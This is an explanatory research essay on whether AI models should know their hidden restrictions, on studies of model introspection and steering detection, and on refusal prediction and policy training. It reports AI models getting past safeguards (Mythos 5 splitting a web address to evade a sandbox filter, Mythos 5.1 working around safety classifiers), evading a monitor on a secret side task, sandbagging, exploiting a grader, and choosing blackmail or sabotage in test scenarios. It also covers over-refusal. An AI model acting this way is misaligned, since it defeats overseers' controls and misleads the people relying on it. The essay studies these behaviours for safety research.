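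The remaining argument is about honesty towards the model. In its constitution, the document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that it is asking Claude to accept constraints and that this "requires trust in our good intentions". In return, it commits to trying to fulfil a list of obligations to Claude. Secretly altering the model's reasoning is hard to reconcile with asking for its trust. When Anthropic invited Mythos 5 to edit the constitution, the model changed the list of obligations in 77% of sessions, more often than any other passage, mostly by adding commitments that outsiders could check.

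How much a model's own wishes should count is uncertain, and Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Mythos 5's stated wish for information is also largely about users. In one experiment, the model had to choose between changes to its own circumstances and gains in helpfulness. It chose knowing basic facts about itself over a gain in helpfulness 67% of the time, but this fell to zero when Anthropic excluded answers that argued from benefits to users. Its preference for being told about its harmful mistakes fell much less when those answers were excluded. On this evidence, honesty towards the model is a weaker reason for telling it about restrictions than the benefit to users.

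#### What happened when Anthropic modified Mythos 5

The hidden limits on AI development are the only restriction of this kind for which a company has published how its model responded. Anthropic kept that account in Section 7.6 of the Fable 5 card when it replaced the limits.

Early prototypes of the safeguards caused reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, which Anthropic compared to "answer thrashing", a behaviour it had already documented in Mythos Preview. As it developed the safeguards further, Anthropic monitored the model's outward behaviour and used internal probes to check whether the distress persisted. The launched version passed this check.

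Anthropic also wanted to know whether the safeguards went against the model's preferences. Models normally lack the information to form a view about this, so the company gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed it, both automatically and manually. The model raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. In separate interviews about its general circumstances, the model could read internal documentation and question a researcher. It asked for welfare checks on changes made to its internals while it runs, and specifically named Fable's modifications.

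Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced the hidden limits, though it still had some concerns. This preference is consistent with the fact that the fallback, unlike the hidden limits, doesn't alter Fable's reasoning. But Anthropic made the restriction visible to users in the same change, so the preference doesn't show that Mythos 5 objected to the secrecy.

The account is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and did not publish the individual concerns or say what it had done about each. Section 7.6 does not compare copies that knew about the modification with copies that did not, so it cannot show whether telling the model would have reduced the distress. The reasoning failures matter whatever one thinks about the model's welfare, because a safeguard that causes them also makes the model's work worse for customers.

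### The case against telling the model

A model's knowledge of its restrictions can go out of date, as the changes to Fable's biology and cybersecurity limits show. A company therefore has good reason to keep the details out of training, but much less reason to keep them out of the context, which it can update for every new conversation. It would be safest to generate the description of the restrictions from the same settings that control the classifiers, so that the description and the classifiers change together.

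Users may also extract whatever the model knows. In a test, Anthropic gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, and none reliably kept it secret over long conversations with an interrogator. A company should therefore assume that anything it tells the model will become public. But a useful description only needs to cover the filter's existence, its subject and what happens when it is triggered. Anthropic already publishes all of this, so the model would have no secret to leak. The model does not need to know the classifier's threshold or its training examples.

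A harder objection is that a model might use knowledge of a restriction to get around it. Anthropic has seen something close to this. In one test, the system prompt forbade Mythos 5 direct internet access, and the sandbox (its closed working environment) rejected its first attempt to open a web address. The model then split the address into pieces so that the filter would not recognise it. In internal use at Anthropic, monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in rare cases. Together with a still rarer kind of misconduct, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own.

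Not telling the model about the filter would not have prevented the first of these, because the model learned about it by running into it, as any model that works through long tasks eventually will. A clear message that the block was deliberate, with an approved way to ask for access, might make a workaround less likely, because a model that meets an unexplained error has reason to treat it as a fault to fix. This is a conjecture, and the deleted jobs show that a clear instruction can fail.

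Tests of deliberate concealment give mixed evidence. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to carry out a secret side task while another model watched for it. Mythos 5 knew the monitor could read its reasoning and had been told not to mention the side task there, but it mentioned the task in nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught almost all of them. When researchers searched for a better prompt, its rate of undetected success rose from near zero to 9.2%. The later Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing such tasks unnoticed. Knowing about the monitor gave Mythos 5 little advantage by default, but future models may use that knowledge better.

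These objections apply to certain details and ways of supplying them, but none is a good reason to leave the model without a short, current description of its limits. The company can put the general facts in the model's context, add a notice when a restriction takes effect, and withhold how the detection works. It should also give the substitute model its own version, since that model is the most likely to receive the user's questions after a fallback.

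### Training a model to believe that it cannot

A developer could also train the model to believe something false, rather than telling it the truth or leaving it uninformed. For example, the developer could reward the model for saying that it knows nothing about advanced virology while leaving the knowledge in its weights. If unlearning had successfully removed that knowledge, "I cannot" would be true.

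Having a model say "I cannot" is attractive because it usually ends the conversation, while "I will not" invites the user to argue, offer credentials or invent a sympathetic purpose. A model that sincerely reported lacking the ability would also have no restriction to reveal.

With a shared base model, however, every customer would get a model with the false belief. Vetted biologists who paid for access to Mythos would be told that it knew no virology. The developer could train the model to hold the belief only when the prompt identified it as Fable, but that would still be training it to lie, and anyone who could imitate the Mythos prompt might turn the belief off. The belief would also be fragile, because the model could contradict it by answering a virology question correctly.

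The greater harm is that a model trained to sincerely deny one ability gives people less reason to believe what else it says about itself. Developers and outside testers sometimes ask a model what it can do, what it has done and why. If they can't rely on its answers, they may find it harder to tell a real gap in ability from sandbagging. The model could also start to describe itself falsely on subjects that the developer never meant to include.

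Models object more firmly to training that alters their honest self-reports than to most things. Anthropic interviewed copies of Mythos 5 saved at different points in its training, and in 7 of the 10 interviews with the last copy, the model called changing these reports a "red line". Mythos 5.1 also refused consent most consistently to training that shapes such reports. Training produced these objections, as the models often point out, so they are poor evidence of what a model "really" wants. There is also a practical objection that does not depend on the models' views. A company that trains its model to hold false beliefs about its abilities makes the model's self-reports less reliable, and the company needs those reports for its own safety tests.

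## Whether models can detect and report changes made to them

Training and steering vectors both alter the model itself, so it might be able to report such changes without being told about them. Researchers test this by making a known change and then asking the model about it.

### What counts as introspection

A model can say something true about itself without any access to its own state. If it says that it is a language model, for example, it may be repeating what it learned in training. To count as introspection, a report must therefore depend on the model's own state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. It must also be one that another model with the same outside information could not match.

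In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls the first condition grounding and also excludes anything a model could work out from its own earlier output. Suppose a steering vector makes a model bring up the sea in every reply. After a few paragraphs the model might conclude that something has altered it, but anyone reading the conversation could conclude the same.

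The second condition requires comparing models. In a 2024 study summarised in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second predicted it, which suggests that it had information the records did not contain. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues found a similar advantage without such training. On tasks such as naming a particular word of a reply before writing it, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

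One weakness of these comparisons is that any two models differ in many ways, so the second may be a poor stand-in for the first. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂), the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better English.

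If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-identical model, such as a twin trained from a different random starting point. Comparing such similar models rules out mere similarity as the source of apparent self-knowledge. Song and colleagues tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download, on grammar and word prediction, and found that a model's answers matched its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. The study tested ordinary knowledge of language, so it doesn't show what a model could report about a change to itself.

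Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set the stricter condition that the report must come from an internal representation of the model's own state. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed some threshold. This rule would detect changes reliably without monitoring the model in their sense. The distinction matters for claims about machine self-awareness, but such a rule would serve a user well if they wanted to know whether something had weakened an answer.

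### Behaviour that training has put into the weights

Research on whether models can report behaviour they were trained to show goes back to Betley and colleagues' *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models to do things such as write insecure code or make risky choices, then asked the models to describe themselves. Some did so correctly, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained them to give such descriptions. Betley's team called this behavioural self-awareness.

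The ability is real but unreliable. It also doesn't clearly meet the second condition, because another model that read enough of the insecure code could describe it too.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such reports dependable enough for safety checks. Their method trains a small set of add-on weights, the adapter, that makes a model describe what it has learned:

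1. The researchers start from one model, usually Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, and train many versions of it, each with a behaviour they have chosen. They built 682 versions in eight categories. One version played down fire risks, for example, and another answered maths questions correctly only when given a password.
2. They train a single adapter on many of these versions at once, rewarding it when each version states its own behaviour.
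3. They train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. They attach it to a version with an unknown behaviour and ask general questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual.

The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. An AI investigator equipped with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The scoring was generous because the investigator could make ten guesses. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description when asked directly.

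Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code while behaving normally otherwise. For seven of the nine, the adapter revealed at least once that the model no longer refused such requests, though none of the models' outputs mentioned the code.

The closest evidence on restrictions that weaken answers comes from models trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute had already studied two such models, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. If the two kinds of model were equally common, only about 68% of the answers claiming sandbagging would come from real sandbaggers (33.0 divided by 48.8). Even with the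 adapter, neither model described its particular form of sandbagging.

The method's main limit is false reports. A model with none of the behaviours the adapter trained on often reports having one anyway. This happens most with the original model, which has had no behaviour added.

It is also harder to get a model to report behaviours that were already present in the original model. One experiment tested two behaviours, each either added after the adapter's training or built into the original model. The rate of correct reports was 22–26% for the added behaviours and 8–10% for the built-in ones. Without the adapter, it was zero. A refusal rule in a shared base model resembles the built-in case, because it is part of the weights from which every version starts.

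Even an accurate report can leave out the reason for a behaviour. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the biases of an automatic grader. It reported 16 of 52 with the adapter, compared with 2 without it, but never reported that the aim was to please the grader.

Shenoy and colleagues have evidence that the adapter draws out information the model already holds, since a far smaller adapter, acting on a single layer, achieved 69% of the full one's performance. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense. However, a model trained on correct reports may learn to rely on other information that usually accompanies the internal signal it is meant to report. This happened when Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report such a signal in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. The model did well on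 ordinary inputs, but when they altered the signal directly, its reports mostly did not change to match. Adding examples with altered signals to the training removed most of this problem.

### Changes made while the model runs

Steering changes a layer's activity from *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction of the change and *α* is its strength. The text stays the same, so a model that reports the change before it has affected any output must be drawing on its own state. This makes steering a good way to test the first condition.

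Lindsey used steering to inject concepts into Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

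Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It and Claude Opus 4 performed best among the models tested, and neither had received special training for the task. Both are much older than Fable 5, so rates for current models may differ.

In some failures, an injected concept affects a model's wording even though the model reports not detecting it. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

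A model under a hidden restriction would not be told in its prompt that something might be altering it. In one experiment closer to that situation, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but the answers in only 2 of 50 trials suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. The concepts, such as bread, dust and justice, were also quite different from a vector that makes answers about chip design vaguer.

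#### How detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how one open model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, arrives at its answer. They tracked features, which are measurable patterns in the model's activity. Some features in the later layers push the model towards "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of others, in the layers just after the injection, each respond to a particular kind of disturbance. When an injection activates enough of these, they suppress the "no" features, and the model can answer "yes". When the researchers reset the "no" features to their usual levels during an injection, detection fell by about three quarters.

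This circuit develops during ordinary post-training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose makers publish copies from each stage of training. Before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model reported injections whether or not any had occurred. After that training, its false alarm rate was about zero, and it still detected some injections. So a model can acquire some ability to detect steering without its developer intending it.

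#### Training a model to detect steering

Special training makes detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether a vector had been injected and what it represented. The models detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections before training and between 43.3% and 95.5% after it, including concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms on unaltered inputs. The best model also named the right concept 71.2% of the time.

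Rivera and Africa explain with a formula why some pushes are easier to detect. The strength of the signal relative to the background is

*α*√(*v*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*v*),

where *Σ* describes how the model's activity varies from one prompt to the next. Strong pushes are easier to detect, and so are pushes in directions in which the activity seldom varies. In one model, detection was near zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% at strength 2.

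The trained models mainly recognised vectors similar to those used in training. When Rivera and Africa computed vectors by other methods, one model detected 64–96% of those pointing in directions similar to the training vectors, but at most 9% of the others. A model trained this way could therefore miss a restriction that its developer built by a method not used in training.

Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards a wrong answer on factual questions, and the versions trained to detect steering gave that answer more often than the originals, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

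The training also made the models worse in other ways. After it, one model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, even without steering. Another's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though slightly turning down the add-on weights recovered some of the loss. Training a restricted model to notice its restrictions in this way could weaken its refusals.

### What the controls rule out

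A correct report of an injection can have duller explanations than introspection. Different experiments exclude different ones, and the results depend on the model.

Injecting a concept into a model might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this effect entirely explained the apparent detections by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Lindsey had checked for the same effect in Opus 4.1 by injecting concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no, and found no rise in "yes" answers.

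Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that more closely resembled the real question. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. During an injection, they asked Qwen whether a different model had received one, whether Qwen itself felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its answers there are weak evidence that it detected the injection. Other layers gave better evidence. At one of the best settings, Qwen reported its own injection more often than it claimed to feel hands (29% of trials) or agreed about the cow (16.3%).

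**Models could detect an injection without identifying the concept.** In the same experiments, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple", regardless of which concept the researchers had injected.

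Correct answers about the injected concept tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen before it began to reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then guess its content, and that the steering itself pushes some guesses towards the right word. They still count the detection as introspection. Such detection would support a steered model's report that something was unusual, but not a report of which subject the developer had restricted.

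A model that reports an injected thought may be reacting to anything unusual, including an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activity alone and wrote an instruction into the prompt, such as telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often classed these instructions as injected thoughts. They still couldn't tell the two apart when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt.

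Opus 4.1 did better on a related task. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly. This shows that it can distinguish a text from an injection when asked about each, but not that it can tell which of them caused an unusual state. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 allowed for both altered prompts and steering vectors, so a model that noticed a change might have attributed it to the wrong one.

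Singh and colleagues also re-examined an older kind of test, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have derived from its internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so success on those tests doesn't show that a model has access to its own state. The team concludes that the tests so far have not established introspection, not that models lack it.

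A steered model writes differently, so it might infer the change from its own text. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested for this with a vector that other researchers had linked to descriptions of pain. Ferrara applied the vector while a model did a neutral task, then asked in a new message what had changed. For comparison, the model also answered after reading the text written under steering, with no vector applied at any point. The experiment does not address whether a model can feel pain.

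The models almost never did better with the vector present than from the text alone. Ferrara tested 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 106 of them, the vector added no correct reports to those the models made from the text alone. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, named the pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the vector active during the question made little difference at the usual strength, and pain was named in at most 1.9% of trials.

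A simple detector reading the models' activity just before the report could still tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, so the information was available inside them. The pain vector also had a large effect on behaviour. When offered a choice between deleting the user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain vector and 16–29% under a sadness vector. This is worrying for anyone who would rely on a model to reveal a hidden restriction, because a change can strongly affect what a model does without appearing in its reports.

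Despite the failure on yes-or-no questions, Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could often say which of ten sentences they had disturbed, but only when they disturbed an early layer. It was then right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A general push towards "yes" can't explain this result, because the model had to pick a sentence rather than answer yes or no.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how hard it is for a model to locate a disturbed sentence. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a simple detector could locate the sentence from the model's activity 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. After pretraining and the later training stages, the model was right in 89.6% of trials. Even in untrained networks with random weights, a detector found the sentence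 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. A disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model that reports its location may have no wider access to its own workings. Rubin and colleagues do not take this to rule out introspection.

The models that succeeded without special training were mostly large, or had the easier task of locating a disturbance. The smaller models generally needed training before they could report what a change was.

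| Experiment | Models | Without special training | With special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues, trained-in behaviour | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Described under 10% of behaviours | 37.7% in the smallest model, 77.3% in the largest |
| Lindsey, injected concepts | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Detected and named about 20% | Not tried |
| Lederman and Mahowald, injected concepts | Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B | Detected up to 54% and 32%; named at most 14% and 13% | Not tried |
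| Rivera and Africa, injected concepts | Seven open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Detected 0–8.1% | Detected 43.3–95.5% |
| Ferrara, injected emotions | Open models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Named almost none | 100% for emotions in the training, 0–6% for new states |
| Hahami and colleagues, disturbed sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | Located up to 88% | Not tried |

### Training that distorts self-reports

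Developers often train models to say that they have no feelings, preferences or inner states. This training could make models worse at reporting changes made to them, if they learn from it to deny anything unusual about themselves.

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured such denials across 115 models in 4,595 conversations. DeTure asked each model to choose a creative writing task "purely for your own enjoyment", carry it out, and then describe what doing so had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations at the first step and denied having experiences in 18.0% at the last. Those that denied preferences at the start were about four to six times as likely to deny having experiences at the end.

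Denial rates varied sharply between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials in 82–95% of conversations at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. This difference suggests that the denials come from training decisions. DeTure argues that a model trained to misdescribe itself on one subject can't be trusted on others, including its intentions and abilities.

The evidence for that last step is thin. Nobody knows whether a model that denies having experiences is wrong, so DeTure could only measure whether its statements were consistent. AI judges labelled the conversations, which all came from one dataset. DeTure also did not test whether models that made more denials gave worse reports on anything else.

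Macar and colleagues have more direct evidence that some models can detect more than they report. They suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B. Its detection rate for injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

Ferrara's results point the other way. The tests included a version of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had trained to stop denying feelings. When the prompt mentioned injected patterns, this version reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90–96% of trials, even when nothing had been injected, and it never named the injected pain. Removing the denial had changed the model's usual answer without making it more accurate. A model that speaks more freely about itself isn't necessarily better informed, so a developer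 who wants honest reports from a restricted model should check them against known changes.

### What a restricted model could report

A model needs no introspection to report a system-prompt instruction or a refusal it has already given, since both are in the text it reads. A refusal rule in its weights is harder to describe in full. The model may know the rule from its training text, and behavioural self-awareness may supply part of it, but the work on adapters suggests that such descriptions will have gaps and inventions. (Predicting whether it will refuse a particular request is a narrower task, with its own evidence.)

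A model should not be expected to report a steering vector, or add-on weights that the developer has switched on for one request, unless someone tells it about them. Its silence would also be very weak evidence that nothing had been changed. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a vector is weakening an answer, and asks the model. If the model detects one vector in five and never raises a false alarm, as Opus 4.1 did under favourable conditions, a "no" lowers the chance only from 50% to 44% (0.8 divided by 1.8). If it detects 2 in 50, as in the test without an explanation, the chance falls only to 49%.

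Even perfect introspection would not reveal an outside classifier, because the classifier changes nothing inside the model. If the classifier blocks an answer that Fable has already finished, Fable's internal activity is the same as if the answer had gone through, so Fable cannot detect the block by introspection. If the classifier stops a request before it reaches Fable, Fable has no internal activity from that request to report on.

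Without a notice, the only clue Fable might get later is the substitute model's answer in the conversation. Lindsey's experiments suggest that a model might recognise an answer it did not write. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, the model often disowned it in the next message. It tended to accept the word as its own if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. But Fable would have much less reason to disown a substitute's answer, which would usually be on topic and well written.

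## Whether knowing the rules makes refusals more consistent and harder to break

A model can probably predict its own refusals more easily than it can detect a steering vector, because it can read the request and was trained on similar ones. It could then warn a user before a long task runs into a refusal. Whether knowing its restrictions also improves its refusals depends on what the model knows. It might know a rule, the reason for the rule, or that an outside filter will act if it doesn't. Each could change its behaviour differently, and researchers have studied the effect of knowing about a filter far less than the other two.

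### Predicting a refusal

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, with no record of the prediction. Gondil compared the model's response with its prediction, counting partial refusals as refusals.

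The four models predicted correctly between 80.0% and 95.7% of the time. A low score can have two causes: the model may be unable to tell which requests it will refuse, or it may simply expect to refuse too often. Gondil separated these with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer picks out a signal. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. The two measures are

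*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0. The sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the model distinguishes requests it will refuse from requests it will answer, and is 0 if the model is guessing. The bias, *c*, is negative if the model predicts refusal too readily and positive if it predicts refusal too rarely.

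Suppose a model correctly predicts 95% of its refusals and wrongly predicts a refusal for 5% of the requests it answers. Since *z*(0.95) is about 1.645 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.645, *d*′ is 1.645 + 1.645, or 3.29. The two values cancel in the second formula, so *c* is 0.

| Model | Correct predictions | *d*′ | *c* | Correct on requests it usually answered | Correct on requests it usually refused |
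|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Llama had the same sensitivity as the model in the worked example, but it predicted refusals far too often. Its predictions were correct for 98.9% of the requests it nearly always refused and only 68.7% of those it nearly always answered. A user who relied on its predictions would give up on many requests that it would have answered.

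The last two columns cover borderline requests, which a model refused in some wordings but not in others. Every model did much worse on these. With three wordings, a borderline request is normally one that the model refused once or twice, so someone who knew the model's more common response to each request would be right about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well. It also had the most borderline requests, 75 of the 300, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. Borderline requests are harder partly because a model has no stable behaviour to predict when its answer depends on the wording.

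Easy questions also raised the overall scores. Two thirds of the requests came from the three mildest levels of harm, which the models almost always answered. The models refused 57% of requests at the next level up. If they refused everything at the top level, a model that always predicted "I will answer" would have been right about 74% of the time.

Confidence ratings helped for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Only 76.3% of Llama's highest-rated predictions were correct, which is below its overall score. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8% when Gondil counted only full refusals. The model often predicted correctly that it would withhold something, but not that it would still give part of the answer.

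The experiment does not show introspection in the strict sense, because Gondil did not check whether another model could have made the same predictions. The text of a request usually makes clear whether it is harmful, so a model might predict its own refusals from a general idea of what AI assistants refuse. How the model makes the prediction matters little to a user who only wants an accurate warning.

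The results are weak evidence about current products, because all four models date from 2025 or earlier and there seems to be no newer run. The study also covers only refusals by the model itself. A Fable user working on biology or cybersecurity is more likely to encounter a classifier. Fable doesn't make the classifier's decisions, so it would have to predict them.

### Teaching a model the text of its rules

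Developers used to train refusals mainly by example. They might use a written policy to decide which answers to reward, but the model never saw the policy and had to infer it from the rewarded answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the policy itself to a reasoning model:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model a request along with the relevant part of the safety policy, and records the model's private reasoning and its answer. The reasoning refers to the policy.
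3. A second model, which can see the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining prompts and trains the model on them, so the model has to learn the policy to reproduce the reasoning.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training strengthens those that score well with a judge that knows the policy.

The trained model can then recall the relevant rule without having it in the prompt. In one example, a user encoded a request for help evading the police and told the model not to print the decoded text. OpenAI's o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, recognised the trick, considered the policy and refused.

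OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks while refusing fewer harmless requests. The combination matters because a developer can always block more jailbreaks by making a model refuse more of everything. But the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from knowing the policy, because o1 also had time to reason, and OpenAI attributes many safety failures to models having to answer instantly.

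A model can also learn to reason about a policy and still break it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on policy-based reasoning written by larger ones. They then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that had first drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of the sampled answers were safe. The small models had learned to refuse these requests but did not do so reliably.

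When the model gave unsafe answers, its internal activity was also closer to that of the original model, before the safety training, than when it gave safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose the answer least like the original model's, which reduced the success of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of tests. The old behaviour had therefore survived despite the new reasoning. OpenAI's models are far larger and learned from their own reasoning, so the problem may be smaller for them.

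#### A better rule

The rule itself can also make refusals inconsistent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, another OpenAI model trained by deliberative alignment. When asked for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics in two wordings, o3 answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded malicious. Under its policy, o3 had to judge what the user seemed to want, so a change of tone could change its response.

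OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model still learns the policy text, but it can now choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer receives the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might be perfectly safe but score only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If a refusal with a clear reason and a useful alternative scores 0.6 for helpfulness, it earns six times as much.

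Yuan and colleagues tested this on two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of direct comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In OpenAI's own automatic grading, safety also improved on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, but it declined slightly on openly malicious requests.

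The released models differed more. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and by 10 points on malicious ones, though it also differed from o3 in many other ways. Graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Since o3 had also learned its policy text, knowing the rules can't alone explain these gains. The change in the rule probably contributed.

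Even well-chosen rules can conflict with each other. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between principles in model specs. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities. A model that knows its spec perfectly must still decide such cases for itself, and they found that models from different companies had different priorities.

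### Teaching the reason for a rule

A model that understands why a rule exists might apply it sensibly to cases its writers did not foresee. Anthropic trains Claude partly on this theory. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude writes much of the training material, including data that helps it understand the constitution and examples of answers that fit its values.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much the reasoning in such examples matters. They used fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and a chance to reach it by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 used these methods 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to use them reduced the rate only to 15%.

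The researchers then wrote new versions of the examples with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. In these versions, the assistant still declined but also discussed its values and obligations. Misconduct fell to about 3% after training on them.

Training on conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked just as well, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved behaviour on a wider set of tests. Since the user faced the dilemma in these conversations, rather than the model, this suggests that the model learned something more general than how to pass one kind of test.

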